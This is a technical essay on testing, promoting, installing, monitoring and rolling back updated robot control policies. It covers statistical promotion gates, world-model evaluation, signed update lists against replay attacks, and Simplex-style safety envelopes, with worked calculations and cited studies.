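A promotion gate relies on a limited number of trials, so it will sometimes accept a candidate that is worse than the incumbent or reject one that is better. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer but the other more common. Reducing both requires more trials or more informative ones.

Statisticians call the first error Type I and the second Type II. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual convention of limiting the Type I error rate, often to 5%, and then making Type II errors as rare as the available trials allow. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

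### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the incumbent succeeds in 80% of attempts and the candidate in 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level, engineers need

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.75\times0.25)}{(0.80-0.75)^2}\approx 1{,}090$$

trials of each version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. At four minutes per attempt, roughly the pace of the phone-packaging robots, the 2,180 trials would take one robot about 145 hours and 16 robots about nine.

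Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials, typically 10 to 60 per setting according to Snyder and colleagues, because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. With 30 trials of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, more than twice the drop engineers are trying to detect. The worse version would match or beat the better one in about 38% of such comparisons.

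Testing both versions from the same starting positions can help, because a hard position then counts against both. Only the positions where one version succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. Two versions with success rates of 80% and 75% would differ on 35% of attempts if their outcomes were unrelated. If matched positions reduced that to 15%, detecting the difference in success rates would take about 460 pairs of trials instead of 1,090.

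Matching the starting positions doesn't remove all the variation between runs, even in simulation. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) ran the same policy twice from the same 100 simulated starting positions, and 22 outcomes changed. Outcomes on physical robots probably vary more.

Engineers also need to keep the result of every trial. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) points out that most papers report only an average score, which is often not enough to tell whether the difference between two policies is statistically significant.

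### Stopping early

An ordinary test is more likely to find a false improvement if an engineer keeps checking the results and stops once the candidate is clearly ahead, because each extra check is another chance for a convincing lead to appear by luck. Yu simulated comparisons between two equally good policies, checking the results after every 100 episodes up to 1,200. A standard test at the 5% level wrongly found an improvement in 16.1% of them.

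Sequential tests let engineers check the results repeatedly as trials proceed. Snyder and colleagues designed one called STEP, in which engineers choose an error limit and a maximum number of trials before they start. After each pair of trials, the number of successes so far determines whether they judge the candidate better, judge it worse or run another pair. A computer calculates the stopping points in advance so that the total risk of error across all the checks stays within the limit. With a 5% limit and at most 50 trials of each version, each check adds 0.1 percentage points to the permitted risk.

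The researchers applied STEP to a two-armed robot folding towels. An early checkpoint had succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later one in 92%. STEP would have needed only 19 trials of each to identify the better one. It needed many more trials when the policies had similar success rates. Two policies for putting a carrot on a plate scored 68% and 76% in 100 trials each, and STEP could not decide between them. If those scores were the true success rates, it would have needed up to about 500 trials of each.

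Early stopping therefore helps most with badly broken candidates, which engineers can reject after a few attempts.

Engineers can learn more from each trial by giving partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose a test, N-SCORE, that works like a series of bets on the candidate. The evidence $E$ starts at 1, and after each pair of trials it becomes

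$$E_n=E_{n-1}\,[1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})]$$

where $r$ is the share of the task that each version completed, and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The test sets $\xi$ from earlier trials only. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, $E$ does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. Engineers can therefore declare an improvement whenever $E$ reaches 20 and keep the error below 5%, however often they look.

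Suppose $\xi$ is 0.5 and the candidate completes 80% of a task while the incumbent completes 40%. The evidence grows by a fifth, and 17 such pairs in a row would take it past 20. A test that counted only finished tasks would provide no evidence from those trials, because neither version finished the task. On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that count only success and failure.

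Partial credit can also mislead. A candidate that usually gets the box to the edge of the cart and then drops it may earn a higher average score than one that finishes on some runs and never starts on the others. Engineers who use partial scores should still check how often the robot finishes.

### Simulators and learned world models

Simulated trials cost much less than real ones. Besides conventional physics simulators, researchers now use world models, which are neural networks trained to predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given movement. The candidate policy receives a predicted image and chooses a movement, and the world model then predicts the next image. Unlike in a shadow run, the candidate's choices affect the scene it faces next.

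Some recent world models predict real results well. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success rates across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other world models. For *PlayWorld* (2026), the correlation was 0.88, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials of each policy.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 0.983, for six policies with 90 sessions each. However, its world model received the commands that the policy had issued in each session and predicted only their results, so in this setup engineers apparently still have to run a new policy to get its commands.

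A high correlation between predicted and real success rates across very different policies is also weak evidence that a world model can compare two versions of the same controller. If real success rates vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.95 still leaves typical prediction errors of about 9 points, enough to hide a drop from 80% to 75%.

*ViTacWorld* (2026) gives a more relevant test because it compared three successive checkpoints of one policy on four tasks. The world model underestimated success by 9 points on average, but the error was 26 points for the latest checkpoint on peeling cucumbers. Errors cancel out in a comparison only if they are the same for every checkpoint. The paper concludes that the predictions are useful for comparing checkpoints but not for estimating exact success rates. With such a large error in one of 12 cases, even the comparisons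 need some real trials to support them.

Other world models err in the opposite direction. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they were. *ProWorld* also overestimated weak policies, and its fitted line predicts a 19% success rate when the real rate is 10%. Training the world model on failed attempts as well as successful ones reduced this error.

A small number of matched real trials can correct for a simulator's bias. Suppose a candidate succeeds in 84% of 1,000 simulated trials. Engineers repeat 50 of them on a real robot, where it succeeds in 78%, compared with 86% for the same 50 in simulation. The simulator overestimated success by 8 points in those trials, so subtracting 8 points from the original 84% gives a corrected estimate of 76%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies this principle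 to a physics simulator and adds a guaranteed margin of error. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. This saving is modest because the matched trials limit how precise the correction can be.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a world model used for testing should also reproduce the risks a policy poses in the real world. None of the correlations above measures this. A model that predicts success perfectly could still miss how hard a gripper squeezes. Simulated trials are probably most useful for discarding poor candidates before engineers test the rest on real robots.

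### A gate tested with damaged versions

In their study of skill modules, Qin and colleagues tested a simple gate on the simulated peg-insertion task. In each round, the candidate and the incumbent each ran 30 new episodes. The gate promoted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the incumbent's. They used reward instead of success rate because success was so rare in parts of training that a damaged version and a sound one could both score zero.

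The experiment ran 13 rounds with each of four seeds. In three rounds of each run, a version damaged by random noise in its weights replaced the newly trained candidate. The gate blocked all twelve damaged versions. Without the gate, those versions took control and reduced reward by 14.5% on average, and performance usually recovered after about one more round of training.

The gate got its perfect score on an easy test. The researchers chose enough noise to push the damaged versions well past the 10% tolerance, and the measured losses ranged from 16% to 36%. The result does not show how the gate would handle a 12% loss.

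The gate also refused 9 of the 40 candidates that nobody had damaged (22.5%). The rates for individual seeds were 0%, 0%, 40% and 50%, so the overall figure is a rough guide at best. Some of the nine may have deserved refusal, but Qin and colleagues did not test them further, so nobody knows how much improvement the gate discarded.

Chance alone could produce refusals like these. Suppose the gate applies the same rule to success rates and refuses any candidate that scores more than 10% below the incumbent. If the incumbent succeeds 80% of the time, that margin is usually about 8 percentage points.

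| Candidate's true success rate | Refused with 30 trials each | Refused with 300 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 9% | almost never |
| 80% | 21% | under 1% |
| 75% | 38% | 18% |
| 70% | 56% | 72% |
| 60% | 84% | almost always |

With 30 trials, the gate rejects about a fifth of candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent and accepts nearly half of those that are 10 points worse. More trials reduce both errors. They also make the gate more likely to accept a candidate with a 75% success rate, because a five-point loss is within the tolerance. Engineers who consider this loss unacceptable need a tighter tolerance as well as more trials.

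### A gate that demands an improvement

Whereas the gate above promotes a candidate unless it looks clearly worse, AgenticRobotics, the system in Yu's paper, keeps the incumbent unless the candidate looks clearly better. In this system, an AI manages the training and testing of robot policies, and a fixed rule determines which checkpoint to promote. In tests based on 1,600 simulated episodes from eight checkpoints of one training run, a rule that required a 12-point lead made 0.001 false promotions per run, compared with between 0.005 and 0.021 for the system's original rule.

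These rates are not directly comparable with the twelve refusals in the peg task, because Yu counted wrong promotions among ordinary checkpoints, while Qin and colleagues counted how many deliberately damaged versions passed.

The 12-point rule avoided false promotions partly because it promoted so few versions. Yu reports that the policies it selected succeeded in 50.0% of episodes on tasks held back for the final test, compared with 54.4% for random search and 60.0% for taking the last checkpoint. Yu claims only that the gate controls errors. This training run improved steadily to the end, which favours taking the last checkpoint. The gate might do better in a run that got worse late on.

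An earlier trial of the system shows why Yu made the rule stricter. One checkpoint scored 63% in 100 episodes, compared with 55% for the previous version, and became the recorded best, but its success rate over 1,200 episodes was 56.5%. When many candidates are tested, the one with the highest score has usually benefited from luck. Yu estimates that picking the best of 27 such scores overstates performance by almost 10 points, so a selected candidate needs new trials before anyone reports its success rate.

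### Small losses that add up

With a gate that tolerates some loss, performance can decline over a series of promotions that each pass. If every candidate is 10% worse than the version it replaces, seven promotions leave $0.9^7=0.48$ of the original performance. A robot that began with an 80% success rate would end at about 38%. The gate would allow this, although an unbroken run of losses this large is unlikely.

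Researchers who study updates to medical software call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that it occurred regularly in simulations when the approval rule had no guaranteed limit on errors. Two rules with such a limit kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the useful updates they would have approved without the limit.

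The simplest protection is to compare each candidate with a fixed reference as well as with the incumbent. If the reference is the first released version and the tolerance is 10%, total losses can exceed 10% only through testing errors. The reference has to run again alongside each candidate, because its old score may no longer apply after the furniture has moved or a joint has worn. With 30 trials per version, this adds 30 trials to each decision.

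The reference also has to change as the controller improves. If the first release succeeded 60% of the time and the current version succeeds 90% of the time, a reference fixed at the first release would allow a slow decline to 54%. Engineers can replace the reference after a newer version has clearly outperformed it in fresh trials.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that standard methods for limiting errors over a long series of approvals assume that the data come from the same source throughout. If a robot's work changes, a limit calculated in the first year may not hold in the third.

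### How a gate can increase improvement

A gate that made no mistakes would speed up improvement, because it would keep the good updates and discard the bad ones. Suppose training produces candidates that change the success rate by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points and a normal distribution. Installing every candidate gains 0.5 points each time. If $\mu$ is the average change and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a perfect gate gains

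$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)=0.5\times0.566+3\times0.393\approx1.5$$

points per candidate, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a given value. The gate admits about 57% of candidates, and the average of 1.5 includes the refused ones, which add nothing.

Real gates fall short of this because their trials are noisy. The next table gives the average gain per candidate for two gates when the incumbent succeeds about 80% of the time. One promotes any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, and the other requires a lead that is statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

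| Trials of each version | Any higher score | Significant lead only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| 300 | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,090 | 1.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Unlimited | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

With 30 trials, the stricter gate gains less than installing every candidate would, because it requires a lead of about 17 points, which few real improvements can produce. With the same number of trials, a gate that rejects only candidates scoring more than 8 points below the incumbent does better, gaining about 0.6 points on average.

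A team that can run only a few trials may therefore get better average performance from a lenient gate, as long as its candidates improve on the current version on average. This does not apply to updates that could hurt someone, and a gate with so few trials would not provide enough evidence about very rare accidents.

Safety checks reduce the gain when they reject candidates that do the task better. For example, rejecting the faster grasping module that squeezed too hard means fewer damaged goods but slower work. If safety checks rejected 30% of the real improvements, regardless of size, the perfect gate's gain would fall from 1.5 points to about 1.0. If they rejected about two thirds, the robots would do no better than with immediate replacement.

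In the three-way upgrade experiment, immediate replacement raised task success more than staged admission did, even though more than half of the candidates were faulty. This suggests that many of the planted faults made the robot less safe without making it less successful. Rejecting candidates with such faults means giving up some performance. That loss is harder to justify when the gate rejects sound candidates because there were too few trials to show that they were sound.

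### Using the same tests again

All these calculations assume that the tests used to judge the candidate did not influence its development. Suppose engineers test every version on the same 50 arrangements of boxes, notice that the robot fails on six, and retrain it on demonstrations of those six. The next version scores higher on the 50 arrangements but may be no better at a customer's site.

The same thing can happen even when nobody looks at individual failures. If a training program keeps whatever changes raised the last score, its candidates gradually adapt to chance features of the test. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish this from the ordinary problem of running many tests. Standard corrections for multiple tests don't fix it, because they assume that each candidate is independent of the test data.

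Their method, REUSE, tells the training program only whether the gate promoted a candidate, and never its score or which cases it failed. A later candidate can then depend on the test set only through the earlier decisions. For every possible sequence of decisions, the method sets aside part of the total error limit. At round $t$, after $p$ promotions and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison may use

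$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit for the whole process. The term $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ counts the different ways in which the earlier promotions could have happened.

The permitted error shrinks quickly. With a total limit of 5% and one candidate per round, it is 1.25% for the first comparison and less than one in three million for the tenth, after three promotions. If two versions differ on a fifth of the test cases, detecting a five-point improvement takes roughly 800 cases in the first round and 2,500 in the tenth.

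Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that classify types of forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds and reused a test set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. REUSE made no false promotions, while up to 20.7% of promotions were false with other methods. Its final performance was nearly the same as that of the best alternatives. Few robot teams could collect 2,000 physical trials for a test set, so the method suits simulated tests better.

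*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) looks for methods that work with smaller test sets. It uses the fact that successive versions are often similar because they share much of their training data, so their test results are not entirely separate chances for error.

For physical tests, the easier solution is to rearrange the objects each time. A recorded test case stays the same each time engineers use it, but a robot has to make a new attempt for every trial anyway, so rearranging the objects adds little work. The arrangements have to come from the robot's actual work, and engineers need to choose the tasks with the same care. In Yu's study, the checkpoint that ranked highest on the five tasks used for selection was different from the one that ranked highest on the five tasks held back for the final test.

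## Installing, monitoring and rolling back a version

Once a candidate has passed the promotion gate, the manufacturer must install it unaltered and switch control to it without jolting the robot. Tests before installation can miss faults, so someone must also monitor the new version in operation and restore the old one if necessary. In two simulated experiments, rollback failed or came too late often enough that it seems a poor substitute for testing.

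### Checking that an update is genuine

Anyone who can install software on a robot can make it move, so the manufacturer signs each update to let the robot reject software from other sources. The manufacturer computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one byte of the file changes, and uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash. The robot stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If someone alters the file on its way to the robot, the check fails and the robot does not install the file. The check does not test how well the controller works, so a faulty update signed by the manufacturer will still pass.

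Signatures alone don't stop replay attacks, in which an attacker sends the robot an old version that the manufacturer signed. Suppose version 1.2 had a security hole that version 1.3 fixed. An attacker who kept a copy of 1.2 could send it to the robot, and its signature would still be valid.

To prevent this, the manufacturer can sign a numbered list of the software the robot should run, with an expiry date. The robot remembers the highest number it has accepted and refuses any list with a lower one. The expiry date limits how long an attacker can keep a robot on an old list by blocking its connection. Uptane, a 2016 design for securing car software, uses such lists. The carmaker signs a new one for every update, as Qin, Boukhers and colleagues explain in *ICAN-DEPLOY* (2026).

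A robot that refuses all old software would also refuse a rollback. Numbering the signed lists separately from the software avoids this problem. If list 57 names version 1.3 and engineers then discover that 1.3 makes the robot drop boxes, they can sign list 58, which names version 1.2 again. The robot accepts it because 58 is higher than 57. An attacker can't sign a list 58, and if they replay list 56, which also named version 1.2, the robot rejects it because 56 is lower than 57.

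A robot that has started dropping boxes may have no connection, or no time to wait for a new list. List 57 could therefore name 1.3 as the version to run and 1.2 as a permitted fallback. This works only if 1.2 is still safe to run. If the manufacturer released 1.3 to close a security hole, going back to 1.2 would reopen it. To keep a safe fallback, engineers would need to add the security fix to the old skills and test the combination before releasing 1.3, when they are probably in a hurry.

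### Keeping the identity record constant

A certifier or insurer can also record the hash of a robot's software and check later that the robot still runs what they approved. If the hash covers everything, each update changes it, and a trial period can produce several different hashes. Qin and colleagues give the example of a million robots that each receive one update a week. A million changes a week would have to reach certifiers, insurers and regulators, and revalidating a certificate typically takes hours to days.

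They propose hashing only six things:

- the instructions that set the robot's general behaviour
- the rules for its environment
- the rules its runtime software enforces
- the names of its skills
- a profile that the operator assigns
- the version of the runtime software

The hash leaves out the skills' version numbers, so updating "grasp" from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 doesn't change the robot's identity. Adding a skill called "pour" does change it.

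This design runs the canary period on a single robot rather than on part of a fleet. The software marks the new version as provisional for 30 seconds and counts problems such as attempted unsafe actions. If the counts stay low enough, it makes the version permanent in one indivisible step, so no other part of the program can read a half-finished change. Otherwise, it clears the provisional entry and keeps the old version.

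Qin and colleagues ran 100 of these cycles on a simulated robot arm and recorded the hash at four points in each. All 400 hashes were the same. When they included the version numbers in the hash, every cycle produced three different hashes.

The hash is constant by definition, because it can't change if none of its inputs do. The researchers also checked this with a proof and two automated analyses, and they concede that "three independent corroborations of a tautology are still a tautology". The runs do show that the update program never wrote to any of the six fields by mistake.

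In a separate, more informative crash test, the researchers ran the update 50 times and caused an error in the component that supplies the measurements during the canary period. The software returned to the old version every time. Without the code that cleans up after an error, the provisional version stayed active after the update ended in all 50 runs. But all the crashes came from the same kind of software error. A power cut might be harder to handle, because the clean-up code couldn't run and the system keeps its record of unfinished updates only in memory.

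These runs did not test whether a new version was safe. The checks before the canary period took 1.7 milliseconds on average because they only wrote entries in a table, and each cycle included only five grasp requests. The design also promotes a version that receives no work during the canary period, so a rarely used skill could become permanent without ever running on the robot.

Qin and colleagues claim that a system certified once could receive any number of new skill versions under the same certificate. They acknowledge that version 1.42.0 of a grasp could apply force much more aggressively than version 1.0.0 under the same identity. An inspector who checked only the hash would miss a change like the 40% increase in gripping force in their earlier example. A constant identity is useful for following one robot's history through updates, but an accident investigator would also need the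 version log.

### Choosing the moment to switch

A robot can download a new version at any time, but it should switch only at certain points in its work. Research on hierarchical control offers a useful way to choose these points, because it defines a skill by the situations in which the skill may start, the policy it follows and a rule for when it ends. The rotating modules in the peg experiment had no ending rule.

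The robot should switch to the candidate version only in a starting situation that engineers have tested with that version. That usually means standing still with an empty gripper and nobody within reach. If the robot switches while it is carrying a box, the new version has to start with a grip that it might never have produced itself.

If an update fixes a dangerous fault, it is usually better for the robot to put down its load, stop and then switch to the new version than to finish the job with the faulty one. If two updates for the same skill arrive together, the software in *ICAN-DEPLOY* refuses the later one until the earlier one has finished, so they can't overwrite each other.

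### Passing control without a jolt

Some controllers have to change while the robot is holding something up or keeping its balance. The danger is that the new controller's first command differs sharply from the old one's last. Consider a common type of controller that sets a joint's torque $u$ from the current error $e$ and a running total $I$ built up from past errors:

$$u=Ke+I$$

Suppose an arm is holding a box 0.1 radians below its target. The old controller has $K=10$ and $I=4$, so it applies $10\times0.1+4=5$ newton-metres. The new controller has $K=20$. If its running total starts at zero, it applies only 2 newton-metres, and the arm drops. To avoid this, engineers choose the starting total so that both controllers give the same command at the moment of the switch:

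$$I_{\text{new}}=u_{\text{old}}-K_{\text{new}}\,e=5-20\times0.1=3$$

The new controller then also begins at 5 newton-metres and changes the torque gradually from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

A learned policy usually has no running total to set. Engineers could blend the two versions' commands, shifting gradually from the old to the new over half a second, but this can be dangerous: if the old version would pass an obstacle on the left and the new one on the right, the average of their commands may steer the arm into it. Stopping the robot before the switch is safer when it can stop. A policy that stores recent images also needs time to fill its memory, which it can do in a short shadow run before it takes over.

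Low-level control loops leave very little time for a switch. A loop that runs at 1 kHz sends a command every millisecond, and a program in Python, which is popular with robot researchers, can easily pause for longer than that on an ordinary Linux computer. *LITHE* (Lim and Clites, 2026) therefore divides the work between a Python program, the "Brain", and a C++ program, the "Spine", which runs the loop. LITHE can link a new control law into the Spine without interrupting it. It does this without locks, so the loop never waits for another program to finish with shared data, and it reserves processor capacity for the loop so that other programs don't slow it down.

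Qin and colleagues regard LITHE as a complement to their upgrade pipeline, because it can swap a controller but doesn't determine which version is safe to install. Keeping the loop on time also doesn't guarantee a smooth command. In the example above, the arm would drop even if every command arrived on schedule.

### Watching the new version at work

After the switch, the monitor in the upgrade pipeline tracks the recent success rate, warnings about operating rules, anomalies and how often the robot needs intervention. It has to react quickly to a bad version without rejecting a good one after a run of chance failures.

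Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts a day and normally succeeds in 80% of them. A monitor checks the attempts in blocks of ten and triggers a rollback if a block has five or more failures. It needs about 16 attempts on average to catch a drop to 50% success. But a good version also fails that often in 3.3% of blocks, so the monitor would wrongly roll one back about every three days. Raising the threshold to seven failures reduces false alarms to about one every four months, but the monitor then needs about 58 attempts on average to catch the same drop. Both delays are too long for a robot that might injure someone, so its monitor has to react to single events such as excessive force.

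Monitors also have bugs. While building *ICAN-DEPLOY*, Qin and colleagues found that their monitor counted actions awaiting a person's decision as violations, so an update could fail because the operator was away. In another case, the monitor crashed during a canary period because only some of its records included a time zone. If a monitor can crash, the robot needs a rule for what to do without it. Rolling back is a sensible default for a version still on trial.

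### Rolling back after a fall in reward

In their study of skill modules, Qin and colleagues tested automatic rollback on the simulated peg task. They used the same kind of damaged versions as in their test of the promotion gate, three in each of four runs, but let every version take control. A detector restored the previous version if the average reward $R_t$ fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds:

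$$R_t<0.85\times\text{median}(R_{t-1},R_{t-2},R_{t-3})$$

For example, if the last three scores were 300, 340 and 320, any score below 272 would trigger a rollback. Using the median keeps one unusually high or low score from distorting the comparison.

The detector caught nine of the twelve damaged versions and never removed an undamaged one. The runs included only 40 rounds without deliberate damage, so a false alarm rate of up to about 7% is compatible with this result. All three misses came from the same seed, where the measured drops in score were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%. The last drop would have been 19.2%, enough to trigger a rollback, if the detector had used the mean of the three earlier scores instead of the median. Because all the misses came from one seed, the experiment is closer to four independent tests than to twelve.

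The researchers then added different amounts of noise to the final version from each seed. They made three damaged copies per seed at each noise level and tested each copy in 30 episodes.

| Noise, relative to the spread of the weights | Average loss of reward, by seed | Rollbacks triggered |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.3% to −0.5% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.1 | −3.0% to 4.2% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% to 12.7% | 0 of 12 |
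| 0.35 | 10.9% to 21.7% | 5 of 12 |
| 0.5 | 17.7% to 27.5% | 11 of 12 |

The detector caught nothing at noise levels of 0.2 or below, because none of those losses reached 15%. It could also miss a larger loss. The negative loss in the top row means that the undamaged version scored 10.3% above its baseline on one seed. A 20% drop from that score would look like a loss of only 12%, which the detector would not catch.

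The baseline also moves down with the robot's performance. Suppose every new version earns 7% less reward than the one before. The median of the last three scores is the score from two rounds earlier, so the measured fall is always $1-0.93^2=13.5\%$. This would never trigger the detector, even though the robot would earn less than half its original reward after ten rounds. A fixed reference, like the one that protects a promotion gate from gradual decline, would prevent this.

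Rollback didn't speed up recovery in this experiment. Reward took about 0.9 rounds on average to return to its earlier level, with or without rollback. The average without rollback excludes one of the twelve cases, which never recovered in the time allowed. The detector could react only after a damaged version had run, and by then the next round of training was about to repair the damage. The promotion gate avoided this delay by testing each version first.

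The result probably understates the value of rollback for robots in service. Random noise in the weights is easy to repair with more training, but a fault caused by bad training data may return in the next version. Without rollback, a manufacturer that releases a new version every month would also leave a faulty one in place for weeks, whereas restoring a stored version could take minutes.

### Rolling back when conditions change

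In the upgrade-pipeline study, Qin and colleagues tested whether rollback works when conditions change after installation. They activated new versions on the simulated arm, introduced four kinds of drift, and counted how often a rollback restored a safe, working state. They ran 48 attempts for each of five seeds, 12 for each kind of drift.

| Kind of drift | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 78.3 ± 15.1% |
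| Different objects or positions | 80.0 ± 16.2% |
| Delayed motor response | 81.7 ± 12.4% |
| All three together | 78.3 ± 11.2% |
| Overall | 79.6 ± 6.2% |

The overall figure corresponds to 191 successful rollbacks in 240 attempts (the abstract gives 79.8%), so about one in five failed. If a robot needed five rollbacks in a year and each had the same independent chance of working, the chance that all five would work is 32%. The robot therefore needs another way to reach a safe state, such as a fallback controller that doesn't depend on the previous version.

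The table doesn't support the researchers' description of the combination of all three changes as the hardest condition, with the most variable results. The combination has the same success rate as sensor noise alone and the smallest standard deviation of the four conditions. The counts behind the percentages are 47, 48, 49 and 47 successes out of 60, which is about what one would expect if every rollback had an 80% chance of working whatever the drift. That doesn't prove the simulation worked this way, but it is a reason not to draw conclusions from the differences between the rows.

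Unlike the simulated arm, real robots can't return to an earlier state instantly. Qin and colleagues list several other reasons why a rollback might fail: corrupted data, missing software that the old version needs, a trigger that comes too late, or a robot that can no longer stop safely. They calculated from existing records that only 58.3% of rollbacks would succeed without the recovery check before installation.

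A more basic problem is that the new version caused none of these changes. A noisy sensor or a slow motor can affect the old version just as badly. In the experiment, task success recovered only partly after rollback. A fall in performance alone doesn't show whether the software or the surroundings are at fault. Engineers can find out by running the old version for a while under the same conditions. If it does equally badly, the robot needs a repair or new training.

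### What rollback cannot restore

After a rollback, the old version may face a situation it never encountered in training, such as working around the pieces of a glass that the new version dropped. If the robot has a box half out of its grip, it has to put the box down safely before the old version can start from a familiar position, and the old version may have no procedure for doing that.

Stored data can also complicate a rollback. Suppose a warehouse robot's new navigation software has redrawn its map after staff moved some shelves, and the old software can't read the new map format. Engineers could restore the old map, but it would show the shelves in their old positions. So they would have to convert the new map to the old format or keep the robot out of service until it has mapped the site again.

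The old version may also depend on other software that has changed since. If engineers have retrained the placing skill to suit a new grasp, restoring only the old grasp creates a combination that nobody has tested. Four modules with two versions each allow 16 combinations, so it is safer to store and restore whole sets that have worked together. A set should include everything that affects behaviour, such as the range of motion used to convert a policy's output into movements. Even the peg experiment did not restore everything, so after a rollback a module's record of its best past reward could still refer to the version just removed.

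Workers who have adapted to the new version's timing also need to know about a rollback, just as they do about an update.

Even a rollback that goes to plan may not restore a robot's earlier performance. In their work on skill modules, Qin and colleagues point out that restoring old weights doesn't restore the environment in which they worked well. Suppose the old version of a kitchen robot succeeded in 85% of its tasks last spring, and the new one succeeds in 75% now. If the household has since replaced its crockery and the old version would manage only 65% today, rolling back would make the robot worse. Manufacturers that keep an old version as a fallback therefore need to keep testing it under current conditions and replace it when it no longer works well enough.

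## Safety limits that hold for every version

Testing, monitoring and rollback depend on someone noticing that a new version is bad. A safety envelope limits what any version can do, so a bad one causes less harm before anyone notices. This works only if the envelope's code is correct and the robot's body still behaves as the engineers assumed.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in *Dependable System Upgrade* (1998) and *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software during operation.

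Simplex combines a complex controller that nobody fully trusts with a simple one that engineers can analyse mathematically. A monitor reads the robot's state and selects which of the two controls the motors. When engineers install a new version of the complex controller, they leave the simple controller and the monitor unchanged.

The simple controller differs from the old version that a rollback restores. It can't pack boxes or fold towels, and often it only stops the machine. A walking robot needs a more capable one, because the robot would fall if its motors stopped mid-stride.

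The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the robot breaks a limit. If a mobile base is driving at a wall and is too close to stop, the simple controller can't prevent the crash. The monitor therefore switches before the robot leaves the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the robot within its limits.

For a machine with many moving parts, engineers usually approximate this region with an energy function like the ones used to study switching between controllers. If $s$ lists how far the robot's height, heading, speed and so on are from their targets, the function is

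$$V(s)=s^{\top}Ps$$

where the matrix $P$ sets how much each deviation counts. Engineers choose $P$ so that every state with $V\le 1$ is within the limits, and the monitor switches when $V$ reaches a lower threshold, such as 0.65.

Suppose a robot may turn at most 0.2 radians from its intended heading and rise or sink at most 12 cm from its intended height. A simple way to calculate $V$ is to divide each deviation by its limit, square the results and add them. If both deviations are at 60% of their limits, $V=0.36+0.36=0.72$ and the simple controller takes over, whereas a monitor that checked each limit separately would not yet intervene.

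The simple controller then keeps control for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching. If it reduced the error measure by a fifth at every step, the measure would fall to 11% of its starting value after ten steps.

### What the limits assume about the robot

A mobile base shows how limits depend on the robot's body. If it drives at speed $v$, begins to brake after a delay $t_d$ and then slows at a rate $a$, it needs a distance of

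$$d=v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², that is 0.71 m. Engineers could therefore make the base brake whenever an obstacle is 0.71 m away, whichever version is driving.

If a heavier load reduces braking to 1.2 m/s², the base needs 1.09 m to stop. With the limit still set at 0.71 m, the base would reach the obstacle at about 0.95 m/s, even though the limit's code worked as written. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, a proposal from a Panasonic research centre, Ando makes the more general point that one instruction can require different safety margins depending on the payload, the floor and how close people are.

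An update can invalidate these assumptions without changing the limit. A new version might have the robot carry two boxes at once, or use a larger neural network that slows a shared computer. If the slowdown raised the braking delay from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, the unloaded base would need 1.01 m to stop. Engineers need to recheck the assumptions after an update. Running the safety code on a processor that the new version can't slow down also helps.

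The cautious solution is to set the limit for the heaviest load, but this slows the base on every trip with a lighter one. Suppose the base can see only 0.8 m ahead as it approaches a corner. It could safely drive at 1.6 m/s when empty and 1.27 m/s with the heavy load. A fixed limit would hold it to 1.27 m/s with any load, even if a new version had learned to drive faster. A base that weighs its load could use the higher limit when empty, but its safety would then depend on the scale.

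### Correcting individual commands

Simplex replaces the whole controller for a while, whereas an action filter checks each command and changes it only as much as necessary. One common way to build a filter is with a control barrier function. This is a number $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the safe area and negative outside it. The filter allows a command only if

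$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that command and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may use up its safety margin quickly when the margin is large, but it has to slow down as the margin shrinks. If the new version proposes a command that breaks this rule, the filter sends the closest command that satisfies it.

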